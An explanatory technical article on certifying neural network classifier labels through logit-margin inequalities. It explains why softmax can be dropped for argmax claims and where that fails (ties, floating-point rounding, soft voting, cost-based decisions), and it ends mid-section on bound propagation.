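# Logit-margin specifications: why certifying a classifier's predicted label does not need softmax, and what such a certificate leaves out

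## What does it mean to certify that a classifier's answer cannot change?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of K classes, such as a photograph to "horse", "deer" or "ship", or a scanned digit to one of the numerals from 0 to 9. Many classifiers are neural networks, which can switch from one class to another after a change to the input too small for a person to see. Testing many small changes may expose such a switch, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. Neural network verification, a field between machine learning and formal methods, tries to provide that proof. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim about it, and tries either to prove the claim or to find an input that refutes it.

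### From input to label

Verifiers work best on networks with a simple structure. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, u) for an input u, so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero. Fang and Serra (2026) explain in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that without the activation function, the whole network could express no more than a linear regression, because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map.

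The last layer leaves out the ReLU and outputs one number per class. These numbers, z_1 to z_K, are the logits. A logit can be any real number, so it cannot serve as a probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries add up to 1. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with three classes and logits (−1, 2, 3). The exponentials are about 0.37, 7.39 and 20.09, and their sum is about 27.84, so the probabilities are (0.0132, 0.2654, 0.7214). The predicted class is the position of the largest entry, or argmax. Here it is the third class, and its probability, 0.7214, is the confidence of the prediction.

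Papers differ on which values they take the argmax over. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits and treats softmax as a separate calculation of confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the softmax probabilities. In the three-class example, both methods pick the third class.

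### The claim a verifier has to prove

Afzal and colleagues show a photograph of a horse from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Their network labels the photograph correctly, but it labels it a deer after a change of at most 16/255 in each colour value. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation.

The fraction comes from how computers store images. Each colour value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, and the classifier works with that number divided by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value rise or fall by up to eight steps, about 3 percent of the full range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, and the perturbation may change all of them at once.

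The perturbation set contains every input that the allowed changes can produce. When the limit applies to each number separately, as it does here, the set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every input x whose largest single difference from the original x_0 is at most ε. This ball is shaped like a box. Other ways of measuring distance give other shapes; Cheng and colleagues, for example, limit the sum of the absolute changes. Even if the numbers can change only in whole steps of 1/255, the box at ε = 8/255 contains up to 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits, so no program can test them one at a time.

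A network is locally robust at x_0 if it predicts the same class everywhere in the perturbation set around x_0. In symbols:

for every x: ‖x − x_0‖ ≤ ε implies class(x) = class(x_0)

A counterexample is an input in the set that receives a different class, and a single one refutes the claim. A label certificate is a proof that no counterexample exists.

A verifier takes the claim in a fixed form. Afzal and colleagues write it as a network, a precondition on its inputs, and a postcondition on its outputs. The claim holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. For the horse image at 8/255, the precondition is 3,072 pairs of inequalities, each keeping one colour value within 8/255 of its original. The postcondition is that the argmax is "horse".

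In practice, verifiers often frame the problem as a search for a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the field's annual contest, where each specification describes a counterexample, an input inside the box for which some other class has the highest score. A verifier proves robustness by showing that no such input exists. If it finds one, it can report that input as a counterexample.

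Either way, the result covers only one box, so a certificate for one photograph of a horse gives no guarantee for the next, as Athavale and colleagues stress. They also note that, however small the budget, some inputs lie close enough to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, for local robustness to fail.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Local robustness compares the network's prediction at x with its prediction at x_0, without reference to the image's true class. If the prediction at x_0 is wrong, a certificate shows that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the box. For example, a classifier that answers "horse" to every input receives a label certificate at every point and for every ε, even though it is correct only on images of horses.

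*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, also notes that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not whether it is correct. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, points out that if an attacker alters an image before it reaches the classifier, a verifier may certify the wrong label for that image. It may equally certify the right label for a clean image, so the certificate does not help a defender distinguish the two cases.

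*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes the definitions behind this confusion. Some papers count an altered input x as adversarial when the prediction at x differs from the prediction at x_0. Others require the prediction at x to differ from the true label of x_0, or from the true label of x itself. A label certificate addresses the first definition, the only one that does not depend on a true label. All three definitions agree if the network is right at x_0 and the true label is the same throughout the perturbation set. The assumption that the true label stays the same is usually reasonable for a photograph and a budget of 8/255, but it can fail for a large perturbation set. If the set contains inputs from two true classes, a certificate over it guarantees that the network misclassifies at least one input.

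Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that also have a certificate. Ladner and colleagues list figures for a convolutional network trained to be easy to certify on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It labels 57.19 percent of 10,000 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 35.49 percent, which leaves 2,170 correctly labeled images without a certificate. The verifier ran out of time on at most 134 of these, so the great majority lack a certificate because of the network rather than the verifier.

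### Why ReLU networks can be decided exactly

Testing cannot cover the infinitely many points in a box, but a proof can cover them for a ReLU network because each ReLU has only two modes. It outputs 0 when its input is negative or zero, and it outputs the input unchanged when the input is positive or zero. The neuron is linear in each mode, so if the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear on the inputs that produce those modes. Finding the largest value of a linear function over a region with flat sides is a routine problem.

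A network has one input x, one hidden neuron h = max(0, x − 0.7), and two classes with logits z_1 = 0.5 and z_2 = 2h. At x_0 = 0.75 the logits are 0.5 and 0.1, so the network predicts class 1. Suppose the perturbation set is the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. For x up to 0.7, the neuron is inactive and z_2 is 0, so class 1 wins. For x from 0.7 to 0.9, the neuron is active and z_2 = 2x − 1.4, which is at most 0.4, so class 1 still wins. These two cases cover the whole set, so the label cannot change. If the set runs from 0.5 to 1.0 instead, x = 1.0 is a counterexample, because z_2 is 0.6 there and the network predicts class 2.

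For larger networks a solver can do the bookkeeping. Cheng and colleagues and Fang and Serra both give each neuron a switch b that can only be 0 or 1. Write g for the neuron's weighted sum, h for its output, and M for a constant at least as large as the size of g anywhere on the perturbation set. These four inequalities then reproduce the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ g, h ≤ g + M(1 − b), h ≤ Mb

The constraints force h = g when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. Everything is linear except the requirement that b be a whole number, so standard mixed-integer linear programming software accepts the problem.

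With n neurons there are up to 2^n combinations of switches to check, although geometry rules out some of them. Fang and Serra draw a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons. At most 16 of the 32 combinations could occur in any network of that shape, and 12 occur in theirs. A neuron whose weighted sum keeps the same sign on the whole perturbation set needs no split, which is one reason small budgets are easier to verify. In the worst case, the number of combinations still grows exponentially. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) note in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

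The scheme does not work for an exponential function, because its curve is not straight on any interval and so cannot be split into a finite number of linear pieces. Cheng and colleagues state that the exponential in softmax cannot be encoded as a linear mixed-integer constraint. Straight segments can approximate the curve, but the proof must then account for the approximation error.

Isac and colleagues show that the problem may be impossible to solve in general, not just slow to compute. An algorithm exists that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether one still exists when the exponential function is added, and the question has been open since the 1950s. For networks that may use the activation functions sigmoid and tanh, along with ReLU and a logarithmic variant of it, they prove that an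 algorithm can decide every verification query if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Sigmoid is closely related to softmax, since sigmoid(u) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + 1) is the value softmax gives the first of two classes with logits u and 0.

### What complete and incomplete verifiers deliver

Isac and colleagues call a verifier sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates with an answer on every query. A sound and complete verifier therefore ends, in principle, with either a certificate or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". It typically replaces the network's exact behaviour with a simpler overestimate of its possible outputs. If every output in the overestimate gives the original label, the proof is valid. Otherwise, there may be a real counterexample, or the estimate may be too loose. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*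 (2026) points out that a failure to certify therefore does not imply that the input is vulnerable.

In the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple incomplete tool came much closer to the winner in finding counterexamples than in completing proofs, which gives some idea of what completeness adds. The tool, SuperSimple, first searches for a counterexample and then tries two estimation methods, the second a refinement of the first. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also splits cases. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples against the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs against 1,982. Part of the gap arises because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24.

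A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but not within any set time. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents its own verifier, notes that complete methods scale poorly to large networks. Ladner and colleagues report that, on one wide CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 14.33 percent of the test images.

Complete verifiers for piecewise-linear networks can determine whether a deployed classifier's label can change, even though such classifiers end in softmax. Softmax is built from exponentials, so it is not piecewise linear, and Athavale and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading verifiers did not support a softmax layer. The verifiers nevertheless settle the question about the label without approximating the exponential.

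## Why can softmax be dropped, and for which decisions can it not?

The probabilities that softmax computes for one input all have the same denominator. Write S for it, so S = exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K). For any two classes i and j,

p_i / p_j = (exp(z_i) / S) / (exp(z_j) / S) = exp(z_i) / exp(z_j) = exp(z_i − z_j)

The softmax denominator S cancels in the ratio p_i/p_j, leaving exp(z_i − z_j), which depends only on the logits of classes i and j. An exponential is greater than 1 exactly when its exponent is positive, so p_i > p_j exactly when z_i > z_j. The probabilities therefore have the same order as the logits, and the same argmax.

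The claim "class y has the highest probability" now becomes K − 1 inequalities, one for each competitor j:

z_y − z_j > 0

The difference z_y − z_j is the margin of y over j. The network predicts y on the whole perturbation set if y's margin over every other label is positive at every input in the set. In a ReLU network each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The difference between two logits is another such sum, so margins are piecewise linear and the methods for ReLU networks apply to them.

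The condition on logit margins is equivalent to the condition on softmax probabilities. If a verifier finds an input with a negative margin, the probabilities at that input are also in the wrong order, so the counterexample is genuine. If it proves that all margins are positive, the proof also holds for the classifier with softmax attached. Dropping softmax introduces no approximation error, whereas replacing its exponential with straight segments would.

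### From a ratio of probabilities to a gap between logits

Cheng and colleagues prove a slightly more general result. For any constant α > 0,

p_i ≥ α p_j if and only if z_i ≥ z_j + ln α

The proof consists of writing out both probabilities, multiplying by S, which is positive, and taking logarithms. With α = 1, the proposition reduces to the statement about order. For the logits (−1, 2, 3), the ratio p_3 / p_2 is 0.7214 / 0.2654, or about 2.718, which is e because the two logits differ by 1. That difference is greater than ln 2 (about 0.69) but less than ln 3 (about 1.10), so class 3 is at least twice as probable as class 2 but not three times as probable.

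Cheng and colleagues need α because they study a whole network instead of one image. They look for the largest total perturbation that is harmless for every input the network assigns to a class. With α = 1, those inputs may include some where classes tie, and the answer can then be zero. A larger α limits the claim to inputs with a clear lead. On a network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden neurons, the tolerated perturbation rose from 0.1537 to 1.2730 when they raised α from 1.1 to 1.7. (They count a perturbation as harmless here while the class stays among the two most probable.)

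A ratio between two classes does not determine the probability of either. If the leading class must be at least α = 25 times as probable as each other class, its probability with two classes is at least 25/26, or 0.96. With ten digits, each of the nine competitors may have 1/25 of the leader's probability, which leaves the leader with only 25/34, or 0.74. Cheng and colleagues' statement that α = 25 leaves only inputs with a probability above 0.95 is therefore true for two classes but not for ten.

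Later work often states the rewriting without proof. Fang and Serra formulate the search for a counterexample as maximizing, over all allowed perturbations, the output for a wrong class j minus the output for the correct class i. A positive maximum means that the label can change. They then remove softmax and use its inputs instead of its outputs, because the largest inputs of a softmax layer correspond to its largest outputs.

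Maximizing the logit difference between classes j and i finds a counterexample exactly when maximizing the probability difference does, but the two may give different counterexamples. Suppose one perturbed input gives classes i, j and a third class the logits (0, 1, 10), and another gives (0, 0.5, −10). The first input has the larger logit difference, 1 against 0.5. The second has the larger probability difference, about 0.24 against less than 0.0001, because the third class takes almost all the probability at the first input. A verifier that works with logits may therefore return a counterexample that does not have the largest probability difference.

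### Two meanings of "monotone"

People often justify the rewriting by saying that softmax is monotone. This is correct in the sense that softmax preserves the order of the entries within one vector. Across different vectors, a higher logit for class i does not always mean a higher probability p_i, because p_i depends on all K logits.

With the other logits held fixed, the softmax probability p_i rises at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) as its own logit z_i rises, and falls at the rate p_i p_j as a competitor's logit z_j rises. In a network, a change to the input usually moves all the logits at once, so either effect may be stronger.

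For example, suppose a perturbation changes the logits from (−1, 2, 3) to (3.9, 3.9, 4). The third class is still the prediction, but its probability falls from 0.72 to 0.36. This happens even though its logit rises from 3 to 4, because the other two logits rise more.

The softmax denominator S generally differs between inputs, so it cancels only when both probabilities belong to the same input. A verifier can therefore replace "horse is more probable than deer at x" with a comparison of logits, but it cannot do this for "horse is as probable at x as it was at x_0".

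### What else can change without changing the label

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. The logits (−1, 2, 3) and (99, 102, 103) therefore give identical probabilities. The constant can differ between inputs, as long as it is the same for every class at a given input. The prediction therefore depends only on the differences between logits, and the value of a single logit carries no information about it.

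Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, use this property to train language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). They write the margin as

z_i − z_j = log(p_i / p_j)

The sign of the margin shows which of the two tokens is more probable, and its size gives the logarithm of the odds between them. The margin also stays the same if one keeps only a few candidate tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, since rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, which cancels in the odds.

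Many systems divide all the logits by a temperature T > 0 before softmax, usually to adjust the confidence. Every margin becomes (z_i − z_j) / T and keeps its sign, so a label certificate remains valid at any temperature. A claim about a probability ratio can become false when T changes, because the logit gap it requires is T ln α. In the three-class example, class 3 is more than twice as probable as class 2 at T = 1. At T = 2 the ratio is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, so the claim is false.

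Wang and colleagues show how little the order of the logits restricts the probabilities. Multiplying all the candidate logits by a large enough constant satisfies every lower bound they place on a margin, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probability distributions can grow without limit.

Changes that treat the classes differently can change the predicted label. For example, adding 1.5 to the second logit alone turns (−1, 2, 3) into (−1, 3.5, 3), and the prediction moves from class 3 to class 2. If a system adjusts each class separately after the network has run, the verifier has to include that adjustment in the network it analyses.

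A verifier can also remove a final log-softmax layer, which many programs use. Log-softmax computes the logarithm of each probability, which equals z_i − log S. It subtracts log S from every logit, so the margins don't change. For the logits (−1, 2, 3), log S is about 3.33, and the outputs are about (−4.33, −1.33, −0.33).

A program that tags photographs may apply several labels at once, such as "horse", "rider" and "grass". It usually gives each label its own sigmoid and reports the labels that score above 0.5. Since sigmoid(u) > 0.5 exactly when u > 0, the verifier only has to check the sign of each logit. For any other threshold t between 0 and 1, it checks whether the logit exceeds ln(t / (1 − t)), which is about 2.20 for t = 0.9. An absolute threshold on the score can be converted to a threshold on the logit because each sigmoid depends on a single logit.

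Whether softmax can be dropped also depends on where the network uses it. Fang and Serra limit the rewriting to networks that use softmax only in the last layer. Transformers also use it in intermediate layers, as *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) notes. Later layers compute weighted sums of those softmax outputs, which depend on their sizes as well as their order, so a verifier has to bound them.

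### Ties

The equivalence holds for both strict and non-strict inequalities. p_i > p_j exactly when z_i > z_j, and p_i ≥ p_j exactly when z_i ≥ z_j. The strict and non-strict versions differ only when logits tie. In the small network with z_1 = 0.5 and z_2 = 2 max(0, x − 0.7), both logits are 0.5 at x = 0.95. If the perturbation set runs from 0.6 to 0.95, z_1 ≥ z_2 holds on the whole set, but z_1 > z_2 fails at that one point. Whether the label changes there depends on how the program that computes the argmax breaks ties. Many programs return the first of the tied classes, which would be class 1.

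Definitions differ on whether a tie for the highest score counts as safe. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, require a strictly positive margin and assume that no two classes have equal scores. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count an input as safe if the original class attains the maximum, even if another class attains it too. The strict definition is more conservative because it guarantees the label under any tie-breaking rule.

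The strict version is also convenient for a solver. To prove z_y > z_j, the solver searches for an input with z_j ≥ z_y, which is a non-strict inequality and so one that solvers accept. A search that itself needs a strict inequality is harder to encode. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* when they checked whether two groups of networks could predict different classes for the same image. Their verifier, Marabou, accepts only non-strict inequalities, so they replaced "a is less than b" with "a is at most b − 0.001". This encoding misses a real change of class if the gap is smaller than 0.001. They also found a few cases where Marabou reported a disagreement although both groups gave the same prediction, and they attribute these to values that differed by less than 0.001.

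### Rounding

The proof so far assumes exact real numbers. Deployed networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers, for which the equivalence can fail. Suppose a network has two classes, with logits 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹. Their exponentials are about 1.000000001 and 1.000000002. Both round to 1, because the next larger 32-bit number is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ away. Softmax then returns 0.5 for both classes. A program that takes the argmax of the probabilities and breaks ties in favour of the first class predicts class 1, although class 2 has the higher logit.

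A tie of this kind for first place requires the two largest logits to be close to zero. Around 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart. Most softmax code subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before taking exponentials, and a gap of that size is then enough to keep the exponentials distinct.

Very large and very small logits cause ties for a different reason. *The Two-Pass Softmax Algorithm* (2020) gives a range of about −104 to 89 outside which the 32-bit exponential saturates. Above this range the result is infinity, so logits of 95 and 100 give the same result in naive code. Subtracting the largest logit prevents this without changing the exact probabilities, but any class more than about 104 below the leader receives a computed probability of zero. The predicted label is unchanged, but these classes can no longer be ranked by probability. The paper's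 method extends the range by storing each exponential as a pair of numbers.

Rounding could in principle reverse the order of two values as well as create ties. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* with the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The output falls even though the input rises, because the denominator at the second input rounds upward by enough to outweigh the larger numerator.

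Softmax is safer in this respect because all the classes at one input share one computed denominator. Rounding to the nearest number never reverses an order, so if the exponential function always returns the 32-bit number nearest to the true value, each step of softmax can make two values equal but cannot reverse their order. However, Manino and colleagues point out that the behaviour of C's mathematical functions depends on the implementation, and not every library rounds correctly. Their benchmark therefore includes checks of monotonicity for the 32-bit exponential and for softmax code. Automated tools cannot yet run such checks reliably. Across all 912 programs in the benchmark, eight software verifiers gave, on average, correct verdicts for 11 percent, incorrect verdicts for 3 percent, and no verdict for the rest.

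A deployed system can avoid all these problems with softmax by taking the argmax of the logits directly. Rounding errors in the logits would remain, and they affect a certificate whether or not the proof includes softmax.

Jia and Rinard used such rounding errors to show that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, can issue false certificates. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, so that the smallest margin in the perturbation set was almost zero. They then took an input close to that minimum and made random changes of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ until rounding made the computed margin negative. They found false certificates this way on two image datasets, for each of several ways the PyTorch library computes the same network.

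The order of operations matters as well as the precision. Szász and colleagues give the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order on each run. They built networks that detect such features of the machine and change their predictions in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. They also note that a slightly negative margin may round to zero, creating a tie that satisfies the non-strict claim on the machine even though the input violates it in exact arithmetic.

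The practical risk appears small for ordinary networks. Murray (2026) studied a certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that computes a limit L on how fast each margin can change with the input. It certifies an image at radius ε if every margin exceeds its L times ε. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none among the certified test images.

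The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. He added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent.

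His remedy keeps the logit inequalities but requires more than a positive margin. He computes a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set, and certifies an image only if its margin covers that bound. The stricter test caused little loss of certified accuracy on every model except the one for CIFAR-10.

### Averaged probabilities

Soft voting averages the probabilities from several networks and predicts the class with the highest average. Each network has its own softmax denominator, so the average has no common factor to cancel.

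Averaging the logits of several networks can select a different class from averaging their probabilities. Suppose three two-class networks have margins of 4, −1.5 and −1.5 for class 1 over class 2. The mean margin is 1/3, so averaging the logits selects class 1. The probabilities of class 1 are about 0.982, 0.182 and 0.182, with a mean of about 0.45, so averaging the probabilities selects class 2. The results differ because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much the first network's large margin can raise the mean probability.

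Adding logits across networks amounts to multiplying probabilities, because each logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant shared by all classes of that network. The product of the three probabilities is about 0.033 for class 1 and 0.012 for class 2. Averaging logits is a legitimate way to combine networks, but it produces a different classifier from soft voting.

Kovács and colleagues confuse averaging softmax probabilities with averaging logits. They define soft voting as the former and use it to measure the accuracy of groups of five classifiers that recognize digits. Marabou cannot handle softmax, so for formal verification they remove it and add up the logits for each class, which they present as an encoding of soft voting. Their proofs therefore apply to a group that averages logits, and the guarantees do not carry over to the group whose accuracy they measured.

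The replacement is exact in the special case of two networks, two classes and equal weights. If the margins are a and b, the average probability of class 1 exceeds 1/2 when sigmoid(a) + sigmoid(b) > 1. Since 1 − sigmoid(b) = sigmoid(−b), this is equivalent to sigmoid(a) > sigmoid(−b), and therefore to a + b > 0.

The argument fails when the weights are unequal. With weights 0.7 and 0.3 and margins 1 and −3, the weighted probability of class 1 is about 0.53, which favors class 1, but the weighted margin is −0.2, which favors class 2. The argument also fails when there is a third class. If one network assigns the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and another assigns (0.05, 0.60, 0.35), the averages are 0.475, 0.345 and 0.18, so soft voting selects class 1. Adding the logits ranks the classes by the products of their probabilities, which are 0.045, 0.054 and 0.0035, so it selects class 2.

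A verifier can still use margins to certify soft voting when the networks agree. If every network gives class y the highest probability throughout the perturbation set, y also has the highest average probability there, and the verifier can check each network using only that network's logits. If the networks disagree anywhere in the set, this test is inconclusive, and the verifier needs bounds on the probabilities.

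### Decisions that weigh costs

A system may also act on a probability without simply choosing the most probable class. Suppose it acts only if p_1 > 1/2. Multiplying both sides by 2S gives 2 exp(z_1) > S, and subtracting exp(z_1) from both sides then gives

exp(z_1) > exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)

With two classes, the condition reduces to z_1 > z_2. With more than two, the right-hand side is a sum of exponentials, so the condition is no longer linear in the logits. The logits (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, −10) have the same predicted class and the same smallest margin, 0.5. The probability of class 1 is about 0.45 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so the system acts only in the second.

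Suppose a medical screening classifier has one "benign" class and two tumour classes, and the clinic orders further tests whenever the combined probability of the tumour classes is above 1/2. With the logits (1, 0.5, 0.5), in that order, the predicted label is "benign", but the combined probability of a tumour is about 0.55. A certificate for the label "benign" therefore does not guarantee that the clinic will order no tests, or even that its decision is the same across the perturbation set.

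The general case follows the same pattern. Let C(a, i) be the cost of taking action a when the true class is i, and suppose that the system chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Action a is better than action b when

(C(b, 1) − C(a, 1)) exp(z_1) + … + (C(b, K) − C(a, K)) exp(z_K) > 0

If the two actions differ in cost for only two classes, and each action has the lower cost for one of them, the inequality compares a multiple of one exponential with a multiple of another. Cheng and colleagues' proposition then turns it into a condition on the gap between two logits. If the costs differ for three or more classes, the inequality generally still contains a sum of exponentials.

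Some cost rules stay linear in the logits for any number of classes. Suppose missing class i costs w_i, whichever wrong class the system predicts. The expected cost of predicting a is the sum of w_i p_i over all the other classes, which is smallest when w_a p_a is largest. Taking logarithms turns this rule into the argmax of z_i + ln w_i. Each ln w_i is a constant, so a verifier can add it to the last layer's biases and check the margins as before.

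## How does a verifier check the pairwise margins?

For a three-class network that predicts class 1, the label claim consists of two inequalities, z_1 − z_2 > 0 and z_1 − z_3 > 0. A verifier can store each inequality as a row with one coefficient per logit, (1, −1, 0) for class 2 and (1, 0, −1) for class 3. With K classes there are K − 1 rows, each with +1 for the predicted class y, −1 for one competitor, and 0 elsewhere. The rows form a specification matrix C, and the claim is that every entry of Cz is positive at every input in the perturbation set.

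The matrix must match the rule that turns scores into a decision. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, has five outputs that represent turn advisories. Ladner and colleagues note that the system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so each row must have −1 for the original advisory and +1 for the competitor.

### From the claim to a search

A solver searches for a counterexample, so it needs the opposite of the claim: at least one competitor scores as high as y, or higher. For y = 1 this reads

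z_2 ≥ z_1 or z_3 ≥ z_1 or … or z_K ≥ z_1

A list of conditions, at least one of which must hold, is a disjunction. Each condition here describes a half-space, the part of logit space on one side of a flat boundary. The label is safe if no input in the perturbation set produces logits in any of the K − 1 half-spaces.

A verifier can search the half-spaces one at a time. For each competitor j, let

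m_j = the minimum of z_y(x) − z_j(x) over all x in the perturbation set

The smallest margin anywhere in the set is the smallest of the m_j, because the order of minimizing over inputs and competitors does not matter. A verifier can therefore treat each pair separately without losing precision, even if the pairs reach their minima at different inputs. If m_j is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample because the network does not predict y there, though it may predict a class other than j.

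Minimizing each margin separately works because the claim requires every margin to be positive. It can fail when only one of several margins needs to be positive. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers with an extra "abstain" class for suspicious inputs. An altered image causes no harm if either the true class y or the abstain class a scores above the competitor k. Suppose the input x ranges from −1 to 1 and the logits are z_y = x, z_a = −x and z_k = −0.5. At every x, either y or a scores at least 0, which is above k, so the claim is true. But y scores below k at x = −1, and a scores below k at x = 1, so both minimums are negative and separate minimization fails to prove the claim.

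### Why the difference has to be bounded as one quantity

Finding m_j exactly takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers first look for a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, so is m_j. One simple bound is the lowest possible value of z_y minus the highest possible value of z_j, but this can be far below m_j.

Suppose that the last hidden layer has a single neuron, whose output h lies between 0 and 1 on the perturbation set, and that

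z_1 = 2h + 1 and z_2 = 2h

Suppose a network has logits z_1 = 2h + 1 and z_2 = 2h, where h lies between 0 and 1. Then z_1 lies between 1 and 3, and z_2 lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting the highest z_2 from the lowest z_1 gives a margin of at least 1 − 2 = −1, which doesn't prove that z_1 is always larger. The actual margin is (2h + 1) − 2h = 1 for every h. The separate bounds miss this because they combine z_1 at h = 0 with z_2 at h = 1, although both logits always depend on the same h.

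Adding a third class with z_3 = 1.5 − h gives class 1 a margin of 3h − 0.5 over class 3, which is −0.5 at h = 0. The logits there are (1, 0, 1.5), so this is a true counterexample that no tighter bound could remove. Separate bounds also give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 here, because z_1 is lowest and z_3 is highest at the same h. If the perturbation set is smaller and h only ranges from 0.2 to 1, the margin over class 3 is at least 0.1 and the network is robust. Separate bounds would still fail to prove this, since their lower bound on the margin over class 2 is at best 1.4 − 2 = −0.6.

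The remedy is to subtract the logits before bounding anything. If the last layer computes z_y with weights W_y and constant b_y, and z_j with weights W_j and constant b_j, then z_y − z_j has weights W_y − W_j and constant b_y − b_j. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the last layer with this difference, so the network being analysed has a single output, the margin. In the example, the weights for classes 1 and 2 are both 2, so they cancel and only the constant 1 remains.

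Suppose interval bounds allow the hidden output h_i to lie up to r_i above or below its midpoint. For that neuron, separate bounds subtract (|W_yi| + |W_ji|) r_i from the margin, while the folded layer subtracts |W_yi − W_ji| r_i. If the two weights have the same sign, folding improves the bound by twice the smaller absolute weight, times r_i. If they have opposite signs, folding has no effect. For classes 1 and 2 in the example, the improvement is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, which raises the bound from −1 to 1. For classes 1 and 3, the weights are 2 and −1, so the bound stays the same.

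Baharlouei and colleagues credit interval bound propagation to Sven Gowal and colleagues (2018) and describe its unfolded form. This form computes an interval for each neuron from the previous layer's intervals, ending with the logits, and then minimizes z_y − z_k over all combinations of logits in their intervals. In the example above, these combinations include z_1 = 1 with z_2 = 2, which no value of h can produce.

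Folding preserves only the dependence that arises in the last layer. Hidden neurons can depend on each other too, and Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use this to build networks that are robust but difficult to certify. In one of their designs, two neurons receive the same number s with different constants added, and the score of the correct class includes the difference between their outputs. For the constants 0.5 and −0.5, the difference is

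max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s − 0.5)

The difference is never negative, since the first term is always at least as large as the second. But if s ranges from −1 to 1, the outputs range from 0 to 1.5 and from 0 to 0.5, and bounding them separately only proves that the difference is at least −0.5. This error accumulates in a network with many such pairs. A complete verifier can remove it by considering separate cases for which neurons are active. The difference is 0 when both are inactive, s + 0.5 when only the first is active, and 1 when both are active.

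### Propagating bounds back to the input

Interval bounds don't capture how a neuron depends on the input. Linear bound propagation, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, keeps part of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. In the basic form described by Song and colleagues, the procedure starts from the folded margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it reaches a linear function of the input that is never greater than the margin.

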